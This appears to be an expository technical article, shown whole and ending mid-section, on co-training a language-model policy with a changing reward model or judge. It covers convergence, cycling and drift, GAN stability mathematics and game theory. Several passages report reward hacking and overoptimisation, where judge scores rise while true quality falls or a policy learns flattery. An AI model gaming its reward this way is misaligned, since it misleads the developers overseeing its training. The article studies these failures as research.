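# Training a policy together with its reward model or judge: when the pair converges, cycles or drifts

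## Training setups in which the judge changes along with the policy

Post-training is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text, meant to make its answers more useful, more accurate or safer. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an update raises the probability of the answers that scored well. In the textbook version, the scorer stays the same throughout training. In many current setups, it changes as the model changes, because developers retrain it on the model's newer answers, compute the score from the model's own output, or have the model grade itself. The model and the scorer then learn at the same time, each from the other's current state. The pair may converge, cycle or drift away from what anyone wanted, and theorems that assume a fixed scorer don't establish which will happen.

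### Reward models, comparisons and the KL penalty

The *policy* is the model being trained, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to each prompt x. The *judge* is whatever scores those answers during training. It can be a program that checks the final number of a calculation, another language model, the policy itself, or a *reward model*, which is a learned function R(x, y) that assigns a numerical score to answer y for prompt x.

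Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give it in this form:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

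The left side is the probability that y₀ beats y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₀ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the person's choice, and training adjusts R to make the average loss over all comparisons small. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ between reward models trained separately. The model also gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

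The policy then trains against the reward model, with a brake. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. The first term is the average score, and the second is the *KL penalty*, weighted by β. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the policy matches a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and grows as the two distributions differ more. When the comparisons are human choices, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to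 an answer that the reference rules out entirely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training, in that sense, as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

### What a fixed reward guarantees, and what goes when it moves

While φ stays put, J depends on the policy alone, and exactly one policy maximises it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from its well-known closed form:

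$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives the first answer 88% and the second 12%. Real training updates a large network in noisy steps and may not reach this policy, but the best policy stays the same throughout the run, and J measures the same thing late in the run as it does early on.

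The guarantee covers only the score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against fixed judges all reached nearly the maximum reward. Policies trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a separate, stronger judge, but those trained against non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. This outcome, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called *overoptimisation*.

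Overoptimisation is also the main reason to update the judge during training. A reward model learns from the answers of an earlier policy, and as training proceeds it has to score answers unlike any in its training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the usual alternative, a verification function that rewards only provably correct answers, and its limitation to tasks with easily checked reference answers, mostly in mathematics and code. Developers update the judge for other tasks.

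The single objective J(θ, φ) then becomes a sequence, J(θ, φ₁), J(θ, φ₂) and so on. Each objective still has the closed-form optimum given above, but the judge changes before the policy reaches it. Scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, so a rising reward curve may reflect better answers or a more generous judge. Later judges also depend on the policy, since its answers helped train them. When the updates to a policy and a judge each depend on the other's current state, the two form a *coupled system*. Gauthier and colleagues point out that ordinary policy updates treat the reward model as static, and so leave out the effect of current answers on later versions of the reward model.

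Changing even a small part of the reward during training can do harm. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case from outside language-model training, in which a language model added a bonus to the real reward of a team of learning agents. When the bonus's weights are fixed, the bonuses over an episode cancel except for a boundary term that no policy can influence, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The cancellation failed when the language model issued new weights during training. The agents also learned from a store of up to 5,000 past episodes with bonuses from different sets of weights, so each update averaged over conflicting objectives. The bonus was only about 5% of the size of the base reward, which suggests that the harm came from changes in the bonus rather than its size.

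### Five ways for the judge to move

The setups differ in what changes the judge and in where they use *outside labels*. An outside label is a verdict on an answer that depends on neither the policy nor the judge, such as a human label, a reference answer, or the result of running a program against its tests.

The oldest setup retrains the reward model on new labels. In each round of Wolf and colleagues' procedure, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, a labeller picks the better answer in each pair, a new reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains against it. Their labeller was a much larger reward model standing in for people. They studied whether repeating these rounds eliminates overoptimisation, only delays it, or makes it recur in new forms.

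Other developers train the judge step by step in the same run as the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model after every policy update. A rule-based checker compares the policy's new answers with a reference answer and picks out a correct one, which an assistant language model rewrites into a wrong one. The reward model then trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. This judge is meant to help the policy, but a judge can also be trained to work against it, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to tell the other's output from real data.

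Two recent systems resemble this arrangement. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), keeps the reward model as the main signal. A separate language model periodically checks the policy's answers and their scores for undesirable patterns that earn reward, and writes penalties for them. In SCORE, the system in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one shared model writes research reports and evaluates them, and the evaluator's reward comes from consistency between reports. Consistency is a weaker check than a reference answer, because evaluation criteria can be wrong even when they are stable.

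A reward can also be computed from the policy's own answers or confidence, without a separate judge. Under the majority-vote reward that He and colleagues analyse, the policy answers a question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Variants reward confidence instead, measured for example by the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. Only the policy is trained, but the reward changes with every update because it is a function of the policy.

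When a model grades its own answers in words, the policy and the judge share one set of parameters, but grading is a separate task from answering. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, out of five, against a written list of criteria. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a training pair, and the model trained on these pairs wrote and graded the answers for the next round. Human data was used only at the start, as 3,200 example answers to instructions and 1,630 example gradings that matched human rankings.

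The last case is easy to miss, because the judge really is frozen. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, study a method called Direct Nash Optimization, in which an answer's reward is its expected win rate against the current policy's own answers:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

P never changes, but the opponent π_t does. An answer that beats nine in ten of the policy's early attempts earns 0.9; once the policy writes that well as a matter of routine, the same words earn about 0.5. The policy's average reward against itself is in fact exactly one half at every moment, because every win for one of its answers is a loss for another, so that number carries no information about progress. (The practical version replaces the win rates with an annotator's ratings.)

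| What moves the judge | Who updates | On what data | Where outside labels enter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new labels | Policy and reward model, in alternating rounds | Policy: scores from the latest reward model. Reward model: labelled pairs of the policy's recent answers | Every round, in the new labels | Wolf and colleagues |
| Training in the same run | Policy and judge, at every step | Policy: the current judge's scores. Judge: the policy's fresh answers, paired with wrong ones | Every step, through reference answers and a rule checker | Hong and colleagues |
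| The policy's own answers or confidence | Policy only | Its own samples, scored by agreement or probability | Nowhere | He and colleagues |
| The policy's own written grades | One model in both roles | Pairs of its own answers, ranked by its own grades | Before the first round, in human seed data | Yuan and colleagues |
| Comparison with the current policy's answers | Policy only | Its own samples, scored by win rate under a frozen judge | Before the run, in whatever data shaped the judge | Tsai and colleagues |

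The column on outside labels matters most for evaluating such a run. In rows marked "every round" or "every step", outside labels should, in principle, regularly correct errors that the policy and judge share. In the other rows, nothing inside the loop distinguishes a shared error from a shared improvement.

### Convergence, cycling and drift

The policy and judge are at an *equilibrium* when their updates no longer change either of them. Each is then usually a *best response* to the other, meaning that training it to completion with the other held fixed would not change it. *Convergence* means that the pair settles at an equilibrium. *Cycling* means that the pair keeps returning near earlier states without settling. *Drift* means that the two move together away from what would score well against outside labels, while the judge's scores hold steady or rise.

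A policy can cycle even when the judge's preferences stay fixed. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated training in which each round's policy influences both the answers compared in the next round and the reference policy. They prove that with aggressive updates and mostly self-generated answers, the policy can oscillate forever if the preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). If the preferences rank the answers in a clear order, similar settings can drive the policy to put nearly all its probability on one answer, which is called *collapse*. Gentler settings guarantee convergence. The long-run behaviour therefore depends on settings that an engineer might adjust for other reasons.

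A training run can settle on the wrong answer. He et al. prove that majority-vote training, under assumptions they check empirically, ends with all probability on the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct. Training that concentrates the policy on answers it already preferred is called *sharpening*. When they trained a small model this way, accuracy rose at first and later fell, while the majority-vote reward kept climbing. The run was drifting away from correct answers even as it headed for an equilibrium, so a flat loss curve can show that training has settled but not that the answers are right. Retraining on outside labels does not by itself remove the problem, since Gauthier et al. derive a suboptimal equilibrium for a simple linear reward model that learns from the policy's outputs.

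When the reward is a win rate, the desirable endpoint in theory is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), defines alignment as this property. But the judge decides who wins, so if it favours flattery, a policy can meet this definition by flattering. Tsai and colleagues add that the convergence guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. In practice developers keep a single checkpoint, which the guarantee does not cover.

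Drift is harder to establish than convergence or cycling because detecting it requires outside labels. In the experiments of *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on self-rewarded moral argument moved from exploratory analysis towards categorical verdicts between its first and second pass through the same dilemmas. It used "because" and "even if" less often, and "must" and "thus" more often. The reward directly favoured this style. The change counts as drift only if people who judge the answers independently of the training reward find the later ones worse.

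### The doubt about prediction

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging that would predict what a given training run produces. The theory they describe starts from an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance on the dataset, and a rule for updating the parameters. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for a science of how training data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour, and gives alignment as the reason to want it.

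When a policy and its judge train together, nobody can inspect the dataset and objective beforehand, because the policy generates the data during training and the judge that defines the objective changes in response. A theory that predicts what training produces must therefore predict where the two learners end up together, and they may never reach the point where either would end up if the other were held fixed. Simon and colleagues borrow from physics the picture of a network rolling down to a minimum of its loss landscape, but applying it to a pair of learners requires further argument. The pair need not descend any common landscape, and it may have several equilibria or circle around one. Reinforcement learning appears in Simon and colleagues' programme mainly as a possible application of models still to be developed.

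Prediction may still be possible despite this doubt. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Developers who control both the policy and the judge can do the same in a coupled run. Using their majority-vote theorem, He and colleagues can even predict where the pair ends up before training begins. They can do so because one of the theorem's assumptions is that the most common answer never changes. As long as that holds, the reward is a fixed function and only the policy changes.

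## Writing the coupled system down and testing whether it settles

When the reward does change with the policy, predicting the outcome means writing down both updates and working out what they do together. Most of the mathematics for this comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became known for producing images rather than text. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced them. A generator network G turns random noise z into samples, and a discriminator network D estimates the probability that a sample x came from the real data rather than from G. Both train on a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

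$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of x under the real data and under the generator. A sample three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets 0.75. At the equilibrium, the generator matches the data distribution, so D is ½ everywhere.

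Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator trains to completion before every generator update, so that it is always a best response, and if the updates change the distribution p_g directly rather than a network's parameters. Neither condition holds in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof depends on convexity and so does not apply to deep networks updated through their parameters.

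### How far a GAN resembles a policy and its judge

The generator plays the part of the policy and the discriminator that of a learned reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, made this exact for one family of methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from demonstrations of good behaviour, a cost function that would explain them (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Finn and colleagues considered generators whose probability q(τ) for each sample τ is easy to compute, as it is for a language model and its answers, and built that probability into the discriminator:

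$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(\tau))}{\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(\tau)) + q(\tau)}$$

Here c is the learned cost and Z is a normalising constant. With this discriminator, the generator's loss equals the expected cost minus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out the generator's samples are. This is the KL-penalised objective J with reward −c, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The best c no longer depends on the generator, because it only has to reproduce the density of the demonstrations, although the judge's data still changes with the policy. Finn and colleagues suggest that this fixed target may make training considerably more stable.

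Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, show where the conflict in a GAN comes from. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the actor is a policy and the critic learns to predict its reward. Pfau and Vinyals describe an environment that randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one and gives a reward of 1 when the image is real, so the actor cannot affect the reward. The critic can still learn which features go along with reward, and the actor's updates move its images towards those features. The reward does not increase, so the critic's next updates lower its estimate for those features. This makes the actor and critic opponents, although their aims are normally complementary.

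The analogy between GANs and language-model training ends here. A policy can earn more reward by writing better answers, which deserve higher scores whoever wrote them. A reward model trained on comparisons ranks the policy's answers against each other, so its training does not push it to lower all their scores. When the policy changes, the judge's next update may therefore penalise or reward the change. The conclusions about GANs apply only when the update penalises the change, but the same method of analysis works in both cases.

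### The joint update field and its Jacobian

The parameters of the policy, θ, and the judge, φ, form one vector w = (θ, φ), and v(w) is the direction in which the next update moves w. For very small steps, training follows the equation dw/dt = v(w). With a single loss, v points down the slope of that loss, so the loss can only fall. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that with several losses, v need not be the slope of any one function. When it isn't, training may never reach a fixed point, and no single number measures its progress.

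At an equilibrium w\*, v(w\*) = 0. A small displacement δ from it changes according to dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of v at w\*. It has four blocks:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \partial v_\theta/\partial\theta & \partial v_\theta/\partial\phi \\ \partial v_\phi/\partial\theta & \partial v_\phi/\partial\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal blocks describe each learner with the other held fixed. The upper right block is the policy's response to a change in the judge, and the lower left block is the judge's response to a change in the policy. Theorems about a fixed reward apply only to the upper left block.

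The eigenvalues of J determine how the displacement changes over time. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some direction u satisfies Ju = λu, and a displacement along u evolves as e^(λt). Since J is usually not symmetric, λ may be complex. Its real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. If every real part is negative, the pair returns to the equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point close enough to it. If any real part is positive, almost every small displacement grows. If the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation can't determine whether the pair returns to the equilibrium.

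Balduzzi and colleagues split the matrix further, into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. (They write the field with the opposite sign, so their stability conditions look reversed.) The split is useful because of how the squared distance from equilibrium changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = 2\,\delta^\top J\,\delta = 2\,\delta^\top S\,\delta$$

The term with A drops out because δᵀAδ is zero for any antisymmetric matrix. So S moves the pair closer or further away, while A only turns it sideways. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, and both learners descend one shared function, as a single learner would. Balduzzi and colleagues named the opposite case, with S zero everywhere, a *Hamiltonian game*, after the equations for frictionless mechanical systems. The pair then conserves a quantity much like energy and orbits indefinitely.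 Most games have both a potential and a Hamiltonian component.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, shrank a GAN to two numbers. All the real data sits at the point 0, the generator places all its samples at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx. The name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. In this version a high D(x) means "fake". The objective is L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), and the choice f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original GAN loss. The generator descends L and the discriminator ascends it:

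$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

Its only equilibrium is the right answer, θ = ψ = 0. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i for the original loss. There is rotation and nothing else. The real parts are zero, so the linear test leaves the outcome open, but the full equations settle it. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is −2θψf′(ψθ) + 2ψθf′(ψθ), which is zero. The pair stays on the circle where it started.

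Suppose the samples begin to the right of the data and the discriminator is flat. The discriminator's slope rises and pushes the samples left, towards the data. The slope is steepest when they reach the data, so they overshoot. It then has to fall below zero before it can push the samples back to the right, and they overshoot again from the other side.

If both players update simultaneously with a finite step size h, they spiral outward. Each step multiplies the displacement by the matrix I + hJ, whose eigenvalues 1 ± hf′(0)i have absolute value √(1 + h²f′(0)²), which exceeds 1 for every h. Each step follows the tangent to the circle and so lands slightly outside it. With h = 0.1 and f′(0) = 0.5, a small displacement grows by about 0.125% per step, or 3.5-fold over 1,000 steps. A lower learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. If the players take turns, the eigenvalues lie exactly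 on the unit circle for any moderate step size, and Mescheder and colleagues observed steady cycles.

Something similar happens in larger networks. Balduzzi and colleagues trained a GAN with six hidden layers per network to reproduce 16 clusters of points. With simultaneous updates, its samples first collapsed onto some of the clusters and later shifted between them.

### Where the damping comes from

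The trouble in the Dirac-GAN is that nothing pulls the discriminator's slope back to zero, even when the generator is already right. A *gradient penalty* adds such a pull. It charges the discriminator γ/2 times the squared gradient of its output with respect to its input, which in this example is γψ²/2. The discriminator's update gains a term −γψ, and the eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

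Any positive γ makes the real parts of both eigenvalues negative. For the original loss, γ = 0.2 gives −0.1 ± 0.49i, a slow inward spiral. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues equal −0.5. Raising γ further slows the return to equilibrium. At γ = 2 the slower eigenvalue is only −0.13, and the return takes nearly four times as long as at γ = 1. Adding random noise to the samples has a similar effect, and the rotation also vanishes at a critical noise level.

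For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed applying the penalty only on real data, now called R1, or only on generated data, called R2. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, provided the generator can match the data and the discriminator can detect any mismatch. Their GANs for large image collections, including all 1,000 ImageNet categories, quickly collapsed without a penalty but trained stably with R1.

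Some GANs have enough damping without a penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, derived the Jacobian at equilibrium for a general GAN, here with the discriminator's parameters first:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2f''(0)K_{DD} & f'(0)K_{DG} \\ -f'(0)K_{DG}^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

K_DD measures how strongly the discriminator's output depends on its own parameters, and K_DG measures how changes in the generator affect the discriminator's updates. The lower right block is zero because a discriminator that gives every sample the same score gives the generator zero gradient, whatever distribution it produces. All the damping comes from the upper left block, which describes the discriminator, and it reaches the generator through the coupling.

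Nagarajan and Kolter proved that training converges exponentially when it starts close enough to an equilibrium, under four assumptions. The first, in the main version, is that at equilibrium the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator outputs zero. The second is that the function f has a non-zero slope and bends downward at zero. The third is that flat directions in the parameters lead only to other equilibria of the same kind. The fourth is that generators close to the equilibrium produce the same range of samples as the real data. The Dirac-GAN breaks the fourth assumption, since a point at 0.01 does not overlap with a point at 0. Wasserstein GANs, which use f(t) = t, break the second. Their f″(0) is zero, so the damping block vanishes, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that they can circle an equilibrium indefinitely.

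*Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) turns this dependence on the discriminator into a rule for step sizes. It uses a simpler discriminator, built from kernel functions of width σ, and a regularisation term of strength s pulls this discriminator towards zero. Near a real data point that the generated points do not outweigh, training is stable if the discriminator's step is below 2/s and the generator's step is below sσ². Under this rule, halving the regularisation on the judge also halves the policy step known to be safe.

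Another possible remedy is to change the players' relative speeds. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator and generator separate learning rates, both shrinking over time, with the generator's shrinking faster. Eventually the generator moves so slowly that the discriminator stays close to its best response. They proved that the pair then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve by making a small change. The proof assumes that the discriminator settles for every fixed generator, that the settling point moves smoothly as the generator changes, and that a generator facing this moving best response would settle too. With equal time scales, they could guarantee only that the pair keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, possibly a very large one.

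The assumptions matter here as well, because the discriminator in the Dirac-GAN has no best response to track when θ is not zero. A steeper slope always improves its objective. Mescheder and colleagues tried training it on two time scales and found no benefit. RLHF pipelines that fully retrain the reward model between policy phases are meant to achieve a similar separation of time scales, with the reward model as a follower that best-responds to the policy.

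### A policy and a judge in two variables

A similar calculation works for a language-model policy and its judge, reduced to one number each. Let x be the extra length of the policy's answers, compared with the length that outside labels favour, and let y be the extra reward the judge gives for length. Near x = y = 0, their updates are approximately

$$\dot{x} = -kx + by, \qquad \dot{y} = cx - my$$

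The constant k is the pull on the policy back to the right length, for example from a KL penalty with a reference policy that writes answers of that length. The constant m is the corresponding pull on the judge, from regularisation or outside labels. The policy lengthens its answers at rate b for each unit of bonus, so b is positive. The constant c is negative if longer answers lead labellers to mark length down and the judge retrains on their verdicts. It is positive if the judge's updates treat whatever the policy writes often as an example of good writing.

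The eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = -\frac{k+m}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{(k-m)^2}{4} + bc}$$

The equilibrium is stable when k + m > 0 and km > bc. If k and m are both positive, the first condition always holds, so stability depends only on the second. The Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty is the case k = 0, m = γ and bc = −f′(0)².

| k and m | bc | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | −1 | −0.1 ± i | Damped spiral into the equilibrium |
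| 0.1 each | 0.04 | 0.1 and −0.3 | Runaway |
| 0 each | −1 | ± i | Circle (an ellipse if b and −c differ) |

In the first row, each cycle takes about 6.3 units of time and shrinks the pair's distance from equilibrium to 53% of what it was. Answer length overshoots and undershoots by less each time. In the third row, which lacks the two pulls, the same coupling keeps answer length oscillating forever.

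In the second row, x and y can't circle, because a positive bc always gives real eigenvalues, but they can amplify each other. With b = c = 0.2, the growing direction is x = y. Longer answers raise the bonus, the higher bonus lengthens the answers, and both double about every seven units of time. The reward collected for length is proportional to xy, so it doubles twice as often. Anyone watching only the reward curve would mistake this drift for steady improvement. Doubling both k and m would only bring the pair to the boundary of stability.

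The second row also shows that the pair can be unstable without rotating. With b = c the antisymmetric part is zero, so this is a potential game, and the pair descends the single function 0.05x² − 0.2xy + 0.05y². But along the line x = y this function equals −0.1x², which decreases without limit as x moves away from zero.

Speeding up the judge does not stop a runaway. If the judge's equation runs r times as fast, the first condition becomes k + rm > 0, but the second, km > bc, stays the same. A faster judge can stabilize a policy that amplifies its own errors if the judge opposes those errors. With k = −0.2, m = 0.1 and bc = −1, the pair spirals outward at r = 1 and inward once r exceeds 2.

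### Step size

The table assumes infinitely small steps. With simultaneous steps of size h, an eigenvalue λ of J becomes 1 + hλ, and a displacement shrinks only if the absolute value of 1 + hλ is below 1. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, worked out what this means for h when the real part of λ is negative:

$$h < \frac{2\,|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|}{|\lambda|^2}$$

The bound must hold for every eigenvalue. For the damped spiral, λ = −0.1 ± i, it gives h < 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. At h = 0.1 the distance to equilibrium falls by half a percent per step, close to the best that any step size achieves. At h = 0.3 the pair spirals outward, and the distance doubles every 46 steps. Without coupling, the policy and judge would each converge at any step size below 20, so the rotation cuts the largest safe step about a hundredfold. A learning rate tuned against a frozen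 judge may therefore be far too high once the judge is trained as well.

An experiment by Balduzzi and colleagues fits the bound. Their game has eigenvalues −1 ± 10i, which puts the limit on the learning rate at 0.0198. Gradient descent converged very slowly at 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and rapidly at 0.1.

Alternating updates can make much larger steps stable. In *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared simultaneous and alternating updates on a game much like the damped spiral, with damping of 0.09 and a step size of 0.2. Simultaneous updates diverged and alternating updates converged. For the damped spiral, updating the policy first and then updating the judge against the new policy raises the largest stable step from 0.198 to about 1.82. But alternating updates can also make training less stable, as they did when Rosca and colleagues split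 an image classifier into two halves that shared one loss. Optimistic and extragradient updates change the update rule itself to counter rotation.

### What the local test leaves open in large networks

All these results describe behaviour in a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, usually without giving the neighbourhood's size. A run that starts far away may never enter it. Nagarajan and Kolter also stress that their theorem does not show that a suitable equilibrium exists.

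Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* that training can diverge despite a proof of local convergence. Their discriminator scores each generated sample relative to a real one, through f(D(G(z)) − D(x)). With the usual f and the sign of D reversed, this is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for pairs in which the real sample always wins, so the discriminator trains much as a reward model does. They proved that either R1 or R2 is enough for local convergence, then trained a small network on images combining three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged early at every penalty strength they tried between 0.1 and 100. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, which R1 does not cover and which at that stage looked nothing like the real ones. With both penalties, training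 was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 combinations. The original GAN loss with both penalties was also stable, but its generator produced only 693.

Regularising a judge on its labelled data may not be enough, because the policy trains on the judge's scores for answers outside that data. This is only an analogy, since Huang and colleagues tested image models. Their model with both penalties and a modern architecture beat StyleGAN2, a standard image generator, on a benchmark of faces without most of StyleGAN2's stabilising tricks.

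Computing the eigenvalues is also hard at scale. A policy and a judge with 7 billion parameters each have a joint Jacobian with about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. Multiplying it by a single vector is feasible, and Balduzzi and colleagues use two such products per update, which adds two backward passes through the networks. But each product tests only one direction, and a single unstable direction among billions is enough to ruin a run. In reinforcement learning, the updates are also noisy because they are estimated from sampled answers. In their 2017 paper, Mescheder and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for a very small GAN, with 16 units per layer. Near the equilibrium, most of them lay very close to the imaginary axis, where small estimation errors can change the conclusion about stability.

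Some zero eigenvalues are harmless. Shifting all of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores equally leaves its preferences unchanged, so J has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Networks contain many such redundancies, which the GAN proofs have to exclude before testing the remaining eigenvalues. Momentum, which most language-model training uses, changes the step-size limits because it carries part of each step into the next. Huang and colleagues trained without momentum because they feared it would make the dynamics worse.

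Post-training runs are also often short, while eigenvalues describe long-run behavior. In the damped spiral, if the policy starts at equilibrium and the judge starts slightly off, answer length moves steadily away from its correct value for about 1.5 units of time, or nearly 150 steps at h = 0.01, before it turns back. A team that stopped at step 100 would have seen what looked like a runaway. The excursion grows with b, even if c shrinks in proportion so that the eigenvalues stay the same.

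A stable equilibrium can also be undesirable. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) leaves open what should count as a solution when neural networks play games against each other. The question is less pressing for a GAN, because the generator matches the data at the equilibrium in the theorems. A policy and judge have no such guarantee. Majority-vote training, for example, can settle on wrong answers, and these are stable endpoints too.

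## Recognising when the game itself produces cycles

Game theory can sometimes predict from the two learners' objectives alone whether they will cycle, even if they start far from any equilibrium, where the eigenvalue test doesn't apply.

### Zero-sum, potential and general-sum games

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Examples are the original GAN and a contest between two policies under a frozen judge, where the win rates add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero. In a potential game, both players descend a shared function. Small steps can't produce a cycle in such a game, because the function would have to keep decreasing around the loop and still return to its starting value.

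Games that fit neither description are *general-sum*. A policy and a reward model that retrains on human labels usually play a general-sum game, because a higher score for the policy may increase, decrease or not change the reward model's prediction error.

At a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If u_i is player i's payoff, x_i the player's strategy and x₋ᵢ everyone else's, the condition is

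$$u_i(x_i^*;\,x_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(x_i;\,x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } x_i \text{ and every player } i$$

Strategies may be random, as a language-model policy already is. An equilibrium is *pure* if each player always makes the same choice, and *interior* if each player gives every available choice a nonzero probability. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time, so it is interior.

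### Recurrence in zero-sum games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied what happens when both players in such a game use a standard learning rule, Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a running total y of what every action would have earned so far, and plays

$$x(t) = \arg\max_x \{\langle y(t), x\rangle - h(x)\}$$

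The first term favours actions with high total payoffs. The regulariser h spreads the player's probability over several actions. If h is negative entropy, the discrete-time rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × payoff), where η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The updated policy is the closed-form optimum of KL-penalised training with penalty coefficient β = 1/η and the current policy as the reference at every step.

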